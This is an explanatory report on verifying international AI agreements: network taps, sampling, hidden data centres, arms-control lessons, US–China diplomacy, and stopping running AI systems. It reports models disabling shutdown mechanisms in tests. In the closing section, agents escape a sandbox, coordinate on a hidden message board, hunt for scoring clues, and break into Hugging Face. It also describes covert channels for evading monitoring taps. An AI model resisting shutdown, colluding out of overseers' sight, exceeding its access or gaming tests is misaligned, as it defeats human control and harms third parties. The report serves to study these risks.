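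The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover's equipment receives the signal, converts it to an electrical signal and sends it on as new light pulses at regular intervals. But the prover could tamper with the hashes at that point, so another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can inspect under a microscope or take to a laboratory.

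Data can also be hidden in ordinary internet traffic. Each connection carries arbitrary numbers in its address labels, and a sender can signal one bit by choosing 5,001 instead of 5,000. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day. The tap overwrites such numbers with random ones, which the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result.

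In the sealed room, at least three sets of computers receive the same data. One belongs to the prover, one to the verifier and one to a third party, and no verdict leaves the room unless they all agree. Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. So a very simple trusted device gives the AI chip the customer's question and compares the chip's answer with the one the prover declared. The device never shows the chip the declared answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot forge a match.

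Both sides still have to trust that the building has no untapped connections. A forgotten cable or hidden radio transmitter would bypass the taps, so the plan depends on guards, cameras and sensors around every monitored site.

### Work that never leaves the building

A tap at the edge of a data centre records only the data going in and out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly stop secret work inside, and that its purpose is to keep the prover from getting the results out. This works well against someone training a forbidden model, because the weights are huge, but much less well against secret research, where the valuable result may be a single sentence or the knowledge that one training method beats another. A prover that faked hardware failures could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day even through a well-protected tap, enough for a short paragraph every week.

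One remedy is to account for all the chips' time, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "compute accounting". The verifier confirms as much of the declared work as it can, then checks whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for all but 100,000 of them, the remainder could perform about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent of rated speed. That is below MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the same gap every month would reach it in about seven months.

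Taps between the chips would reveal more about what a data centre is doing than taps at its edge, but they would cost more. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the upfront cost at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost for taps at the edge and 0.2 to 1.5 per cent for optical taps inside. There is so much traffic inside that these taps would probably record only a random sample of it. Many of the shortest links use copper, which is harder to tap, and tapping them would require help from the companies that make the connecting hardware.

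Taps cannot monitor a data centre that the verifier does not know about. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not address hidden sites.

### What a random sample can catch

Rerunning everything would take as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier relies on samples. Suppose it checks 0.1 per cent of workloads at random, and a violation requires 5,000 forbidden workloads. Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 5,000 are left out is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The verifier therefore has about a 99.3 per cent chance of checking at least one.

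The verifier has an advantage because the prover, the state being checked, has to avoid being caught. A criminal hacker can fail repeatedly and try again, but a state that wants to break a treaty while remaining in it has to stay hidden every time. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. To deter it, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught only has to exceed what the state expects to gain, so detection need not be certain.

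However, a check can cover a forbidden workload without detecting the violation. The table keeps the 0.1 per cent sample and the 5,000 workloads, but varies how often checks detect the violations they cover.

| Violations recognised when checked | Chance of catching at least one | Cost of getting caught must exceed the gain by |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 1.01 times |
| Half | 91.8% | 1.1 times |
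| One in ten | 39% | 2.5 times |
| One in a hundred | 4.9% | 20.5 times |

Some violations are easy to recognise, such as using a model that isn't on an approved list. Deciding whether a piece of code belongs to a forbidden AI project or an ordinary app takes judgement, and an exact rerun can't settle it because it proves only that the prover's record is true. Cankaya hopes to use AI inspectors for such judgements, but the inspectors would have to resist attempts to trick them. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, which helps because a cheat can't know what future software will detect.

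The 99.3 per cent figure also assumes that every forbidden workload passes through a tap, that the prover cannot predict the sample, and that the violation consists of many separate pieces. If the prover could pack the same work into 500 larger jobs, the chance of checking at least one would fall to 39 per cent. Verifiers should therefore record work in the smallest units they can.

A sample of 0.1 per cent may be larger than a treaty needs. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could give about 8.6 billion answers of 2,000 tokens a day, so the verifier would have to rerun 8.6 million of them. It needs that many to catch 5,000 forbidden answers, but a secret training run would take up a far larger share of the cluster, so fewer checks would catch it. If the prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding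 at least one false record, however big the cluster is. Repeating those checks daily for ten days would give the same chance if only 0.01 per cent of records were false. Sampling is therefore much better suited to a cap on training than to a ban on particular uses.

### False alarms and blame

Suppose a cluster runs 5 million workloads, of which 5,000 are forbidden. A 0.1 per cent sample contains 5,000 workloads, about five of them forbidden. If technical faults cause one in 1,000 checks of permitted workloads to fail, the verifier also gets about five false alarms. An honest state would produce about five false alarms too, so a few alarms would be weak evidence of cheating. If only one in 100,000 such checks failed, the verifier would get a false alarm about once in every 20 samples, and five failures in one sample would be very hard to explain as technical faults.

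Cankaya warns that checks won't deter a state that can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if a rival treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya recalls that intelligence agencies were wrongly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Extensive testing before a treaty takes effect would show how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating, which may be as important as improving the detection rate. The verifier can also repeat a failed check, because the prover has kept the data. Repeating it would resolve a temporary fault in the checking equipment, but not a mistake in the prover's logs.

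Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond in steps when doubts remain. It could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks there or a temporary shutdown, and eventually impose partial penalties.

Even when a violation is proven, it may be unclear who is responsible. A customer may have deceived a cloud company, or a company may have deceived its government. Baker and colleagues would require companies and governments to report violations on their own premises or territory. They are well placed to notice first, so their silence would suggest that they were involved. That inference seems hasty, since a government that was merely careless would stay silent too. AI agents make blame still harder to assign. OpenAI's agents went against their supervisors' instructions when they attacked Hugging Face, and a state could claim, truthfully or not, that its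 own systems had also disobeyed.

### Inspections, on-chip checks and zero-knowledge proofs

Besides using taps, inspectors can visit a site, count the hardware and look for unexpected rooms or cables. These visits could start soon, and arms inspectors have long worked with an escort from the host country to protect its secrets. But inspectors cannot tell from looking at a chip what it has been used to calculate.

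Checks built into the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. Many AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test models for safety. As with attestation, the difficulty is that a hostile owner may try to defeat the check. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. Makers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after sale, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

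A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics in place of a trusted machine. The prover proves that a particular answer came from a particular model, and anyone can check the proof without learning the model's weights. The verifier's equipment would not handle the prover's secrets, so the sealed room would be unnecessary. The taps would still be needed, because a proof about one piece of work does not rule out other work.

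The drawback is the computing power needed to produce the proofs. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass through 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. An H100 could do the underlying calculation in well under a second. At 803 seconds per proof, 30 A100s could produce 3,200 proofs a day, which is affordable, but proving 8.6 million answers a day would take about 80,000. The work per proof appears to grow more slowly than the size of the model. If the reported trend held, a model 100 times larger would need only about ten times as much work per proof, but nobody has shown that it holds at that size.

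| Method | Published cost | Readiness | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and interviews | Relatively cheap, according to Baker and colleagues | Usable soon | The site's layout and hardware, and anything staff let slip |
| Checks built into chips | $120 billion to replace 4 million insecure H100s | Basic versions in use, but not secure against a hostile state | Very little, if the security holds |
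| Taps at the edge, with recomputation | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for taps and under 1% for storage | Parts on sale, full system untested | Hashes and a verdict |
| Optical taps between chips | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost | Needs more engineering | Hashes and a verdict |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 803 seconds of chip time per pass for a 13-billion-weight model | Working for fairly small models | Usually the model's structure, but not its weights |

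The figures for taps and storage exclude the guards, the sealed rooms and their computers. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a total below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. Even 10 per cent would be modest given what is at stake, so cost is unlikely to be decisive. The bigger obstacle is that the taps are not yet proven. A treaty signed soon would have to begin with inspections, interviews and spying, and add taps as engineers showed that they worked.

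### What engineers have built

Most of the parts for a tap already exist. Fibre splitters are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to remove hidden signals from traffic. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's answers exactly repeatable, and in a small demonstration Cankaya reproduced the rounding errors of a model with 4 billion weights. Arms-control researchers have built machines that analyse secret measurements of a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail.

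Nobody has yet combined the taps, the mutual watching and the sealed room into a complete system, or had professional attackers test them. Engineers would have to rebuild the signal-removing device in simpler hardware that is harder to sabotage. They also lack a cheap way to protect a whole data centre against leaks through radio waves or power lines. The sealed rooms would need even better protection, because they hold equipment that belongs to a rival.

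Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months, using a single server to stand in for the data centre. A government that is serious about a future treaty has little excuse not to fund this. But the demonstration would show only whether the parts work together. It is much harder to establish whether the system could withstand the intelligence services of the United States or China, and Cankaya notes that an attacker could practise in secret on a copy.

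### Hidden data centres

All these methods start from a list of known clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, finding unknown clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail. They also argue that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known clusters than on finding unknown ones.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so satellites could help to enforce a limit near today's frontier. Satellites would be nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in three days and a much smaller site could reach within weeks. The smallest clusters that MIRI wants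 to register use about 20 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of what satellites can reliably detect.

There are also many chips that could be hidden. Epoch AI could not trace some frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most are probably in ordinary use, but 100,000 chips, about 3 per cent of the 3.36 million, would fill ten sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

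A state could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the sea would usually disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and many faults require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. The state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

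Construction would also attract attention. Building the pressure vessels takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other countries can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary factory. The underwater case still suggests that the best time to find a hidden data centre is during construction, which states may miss if they start looking only after they sign a treaty.

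Chip records and informants can reveal sites that satellites cannot. Suppliers, builders and former employees may know where a missing shipment went. Smaller sites are harder to find this way because fewer people work on them. Until chip factories come under reliable control, every month of unmonitored sales adds to the chips that inspectors would have to find.

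## Would rival states accept inspection and keep an agreement?

If engineers solved all these problems, the United States and China would still have to let each other's equipment into their most valuable data centres, and each would have to believe it gained more by keeping the agreement than by cheating. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to be open to a deal before enforcement matters. Even then, each will hold out for the best terms it can get.

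### When inspection reveals too much

An arms race costs both rivals money that an agreement would save, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the inspectors would also learn other things about the state. A deal therefore requires inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and the rivals go on arming although both would prefer to stop. In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

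Iraq in the 1990s shows how a state's resistance to inspection can be misread. The United States wanted inspectors to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service, where weapons work could have been hidden. The same visits would have shown how to get at Saddam, whom Washington was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the searches, and American officials took this as evidence of a weapons programme that Iraq had suspended. A country that closed a data centre to inspectors could likewise be hiding a forbidden training run, or only its intelligence work.

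Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Spies could count battleships in the shipyards, so nobody needed inspectors. Limiting aircraft would have required them, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. A frontier data centre is about as easy to spot as a battleship, but its work is as hard to classify as an aircraft factory's output.

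*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI worsens the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. One cluster may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Records that show whether a training run stayed within a limit could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how often its chips fail. AI systems could combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data to work out a laboratory's schedule, and more capable systems could learn more from the same records years later. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely, because the inspected country restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it ask for more.

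Suspicion is already high. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

Negotiators have sometimes softened the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides reached a deal after they narrowed the access and American engineers devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing anything about other missiles. Network taps that give the verifier only hashes and a verdict are meant to do the same for AI. Daley calls this property "filterability" and considers it unproven against a hostile state. That seems right, but it is a reason to test the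 taps rather than assume they will fail.

### A game of restraint and cheating

Suppose two states have promised restraint. Each gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both race. A state that cheats without getting caught gets 4. If the other side catches it, that side starts racing too, and the cheat gets 1. When the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

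Restraint pays 3, so it is the better choice when p is more than one in three.

A payoff of 4 for undetected cheating may be much too low if the winner of an AI race would dominate its rival for good. If the payoff is V for undetected cheating and D for detected cheating, restraint, with its payoff of 3, is better when the probability of detection, p, exceeds (V − 3)/(V − D).

| Undetected cheating pays | Detected cheating pays | Chance of detection must exceed |
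|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% |
| More than 3 | 3 or more | No rate is enough |

A larger prize raises the required detection rate towards 100 per cent but never past it. No rate is enough if a state that cheats and gets caught still does as well as it would have by complying. This could happen because it is caught too late to undo its lead, or because nobody responds. It also happens if a state expects to win an open race and values that race at 3 or more, in which case it has no reason to sign.

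The speed of detection therefore matters as much as the rate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that if checks run almost in real time, a cheat would have to secure its advantage within perhaps a few hours. In Gan's model of a pause, the threshold is 32 per cent, almost the same as in the simple game, but the cheat must be discovered before it catches up with the paused leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, because the cheat has more compute by then, so monitoring has to become about twice as intensive. If the weaker country had as much compute as the leader from the start, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring.

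Gan also points out that at the threshold, a country that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. That offers little protection against a rival that miscalculates or takes the gamble. In Gan's example, cutting the chance of success to one in ten would take about six times as much monitoring, several times more than either country would agree to pay for.

Fear of losing control of AI changes the payoffs of racing and pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each pause or race, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each pauses even if the other races, and inspection hardly matters. With somewhat less fear, each prefers a joint pause but worries about pausing alone, so inspection can determine whether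 they pause. With less fear still, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the country behind it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards restraint, and cite open letters and opinion polls. These are good evidence that experts and voters are worried, but much weaker evidence of what American and Chinese leaders believe. In the model, only the governments' beliefs affect the outcome.

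### Lessons from arms control

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were necessary because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from technical experts. Opponents of a ban also exploited real uncertainties, such as whether a huge underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

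Negotiators can save a deal by leaving out whatever is hardest to check. An AI agreement might do this by covering large training runs but not secret research, though the danger could lie in that research. A limit on the size of training runs would also become less effective over time, unlike a limit on the size of nuclear explosions, because a run of a given size produces a better model every year.

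The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best example of large-scale inspection. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency compares what a country declares with what its inspectors find and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other governments, so no single source has to be complete. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of such outside information about AI, because they would not need anyone's permission. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware is less feasible for now, since no international body has the power to demand one.

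Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. People qualified to do this are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international arms inspectors. A political difference may matter more. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to bind the two strongest powers.

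The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 bound the two strongest powers and worked for a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, some thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while their Soviet counterparts did the same in Utah. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the treaty with helping to stabilise relations between East and West. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile, which Russia denied. Good inspections reassured both sides for years but could not keep a country in the treaty once its government wanted to leave.

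Missiles are also easier to police than AI models, because a missile has to leave the factory through a gate and can't be copied over a network. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so hiding a few missiles would have gained them little. A country could gain far more from a hidden project to build superintelligence, which puts such a project near the bottom of the table above.

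The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that states are really competing over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to a treaty banning "dangerous AI" in general, but it is weaker against limits on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

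Cold War examples may not impress Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which its writer reminded a Chinese counterpart how long the superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Where diplomacy stands

Before 2026, the main agreement on AI between the United States and China was modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

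The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under President Trump in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Still, if AI agents from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation through the channel might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack.

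Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, but neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders also disagree publicly about wider cooperation, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

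Other countries have tried to act without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States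 rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

None of these steps limits what a country may build or lets one country check another. The incident channel comes closest to something a treaty could build on, because it gives officials a routine for sharing bad news, but each government still decides what to report.

### Ways to reach a deal

A major shock could change governments' minds quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, both of which led to fast international cooperation. But MIRI warns that the first disaster could be too large to survive.

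*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer limits on both countries and be ready to throttle trade if China refuses. Throttling trade would make it more expensive for China to stay out, but it would also hurt American companies, and China could retaliate by restricting exports that the United States needs. Pressure might get China to sign, but a country that signs under duress has more reason to cheat, so the deal would need stronger inspection than one that both sides wanted.

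The United States could also offer China something it wants. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that lasting arms agreements have served several purposes at once, including giving each side hope of an advantage. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But this concession would make the agreement harder to keep. With more chips, China could catch up faster if it cheated, and in Gan's model faster catch-up sharply increases the monitoring required. Washington could reduce the problem by selling chips only to sites that inspectors can monitor.

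In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs and on the steps that each must slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. The two governments would need to agree on which catastrophes they both want to avoid, but they would not need to share values or settle on a permanent speed limit.

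An attractive way to begin is an agreement under which neither country has to give anything up until a warning sign appears. But apart from the use of compute, most of the signs are visible only inside the companies, and a government that is ahead in AI would be tempted to deny seeing one. Even METR and Anthropic, which are not military rivals, disagreed over Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

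In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries first agree on something none of them could easily oppose, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. The first step would be very hard to verify because inference takes so little hardware.

In Daley's example, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This is more modest than a cap because development would continue. A country that only wants to avoid surprises could accept it, but a leading country that expects a decisive advantage would not. Joint technical tests could start before any treaty. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the later nuclear test ban began this way, but their work took two decades.

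Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel would make limits on military AI easier to check, but it would offer little protection if a civilian laboratory lost control of its own model.

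The most achievable of these seems to be declaring large training runs, then adding Wagman's warning signs as each side learns to check them. This would not stop a dangerous project by itself, but it would give both governments practice in checking each other while the stakes are lower. The two countries could also promise not to hide data centres from each other's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven bans on concealment in past arms agreements, all between two parties.

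### Enforcement and states outside the deal

In the simple game, the punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. Racing would hurt that country too, so the threat has to be believable. In Gan's model, it is believable only if the position the country would recover is worth more than the extra expense and the extra risk of catastrophe. The more dangerous both governments think a race would be, the more they want the agreement, but the less convincingly either can threaten to abandon it. Daley suggests milder penalties that a government would be more willing to use, such as closer inspection and loss of access to the other country's market.

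The response to cheating also has to be quick. In Gan's example, cooperation would last less than 11 months instead of almost 19 if the other country needed two months to restart its own programme. If the cheating were discovered only after the cheat had trained and copied its model, most penalties would come too late to matter.

A "challenge" inspection requires a state willing to accuse another of a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states do not invoke their right to one when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. The United States and China are themselves great powers, so other members might be even more reluctant to accuse them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. This would spare governments a diplomatic fight over each suspicion, but only if the two sides had agreed in advance on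 how many false alarms they could tolerate.

An agreement between two countries would leave out many others that already have chips. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, host data centres that a party could rent to evade the agreement. Daley acknowledges that a working system would need the cooperation of such countries. It would probably also need inspectors from a common institution, because dozens of governments cannot easily inspect one another. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, institutions supplied the inspectors in about 47 per cent of cases under multilateral agreements and 5 per cent under bilateral ones.

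Many of these countries would want something in return. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". MIRI's draft treaty would normally refuse chips to outsiders, which would confirm that fear and might push them towards any supplier willing to ignore the rules. Nuclear diplomacy offers a better model, because countries that accept safeguards can get help with civilian nuclear technology. The AI equivalent would be guaranteed access to computing power in monitored data centres, which would cost the leading powers some money but give other countries a reason to report hidden data centres.

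## Can AI systems be stopped once they are running?

Treaties, laws and company policies on dangerous AI all rely on someone being able to stop it. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run needs a way to end it, and a company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers needs a way to shut them down. How hard this is depends mostly on what they are trying to stop.

### Five kinds of stopping

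| Target | Who can act | Speed once they decide | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process, such as a single running agent | The operator or its monitoring software | Seconds | Other agents carry on, using notes and passwords the first one left behind |
| A company's model | The company, sometimes on a government's orders | Hours to days | Overlooked or stolen copies |
| A data centre | The operator, the power company or the government | Minutes if the staff cooperate | Backup generators, and copies at other sites |
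| Weights already released to the public | Nobody | No full recall is possible | Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep them |
| Development in several countries | Governments acting together | Probably months or years | Hidden chips, and states that refuse to take part |

These speeds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which can be much longer. To shut down a data centre by cutting its power, someone may also have to enter the building and switch off the backup batteries and generators. Every other customer of the site then loses service, and the model can still be restarted because its weights remain on the disks.

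### Why a system might resist

An AI system pursuing a goal is usually less likely to reach it once switched off, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, even if it does not fear death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when that reason would disappear.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that has the same goal as a human but is unsure what that goal is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

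Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case is real, the human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

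Humans make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if the human errs less than a third of the time. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it can tolerate.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
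|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain of what the human wants gains nothing by waiting for approval, and loses if the human might veto its action by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. This is worrying because a very capable system might be both more confident than today's models and better at spotting human mistakes.

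The bigger problem is the assumption that the robot shares the human's goals, which developers do not know how to guarantee. Suppose instead that a system scores 10 for finishing its task, whether or not the result is good for anyone. Giving a human a veto then cuts its expected score from 10 to 8, however wise the human is, so the system has a reason to get around the off switch if it can.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether language models resist being shut down. It gave thirteen models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. In the worst case, a model did so in 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Rates varied widely between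 models and with the wording of the instructions, so some of the resistance may come from confusion about which instruction takes priority, though a model that disables the mechanism out of confusion is still hard to stop.

The models in those tests date from 2025. The richest evidence about newer ones comes from an accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model never meant for release drove most of the incident that followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

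The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. They found flaws in a shared software store, which they used to reach the internet and to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

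The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's technical report and its public summary allow a fairly exact timeline.

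| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handle the July outage do not grasp how serious this is. |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the software store, which happens to erase the message board. Agents create a new one on 8 July. |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. |
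| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
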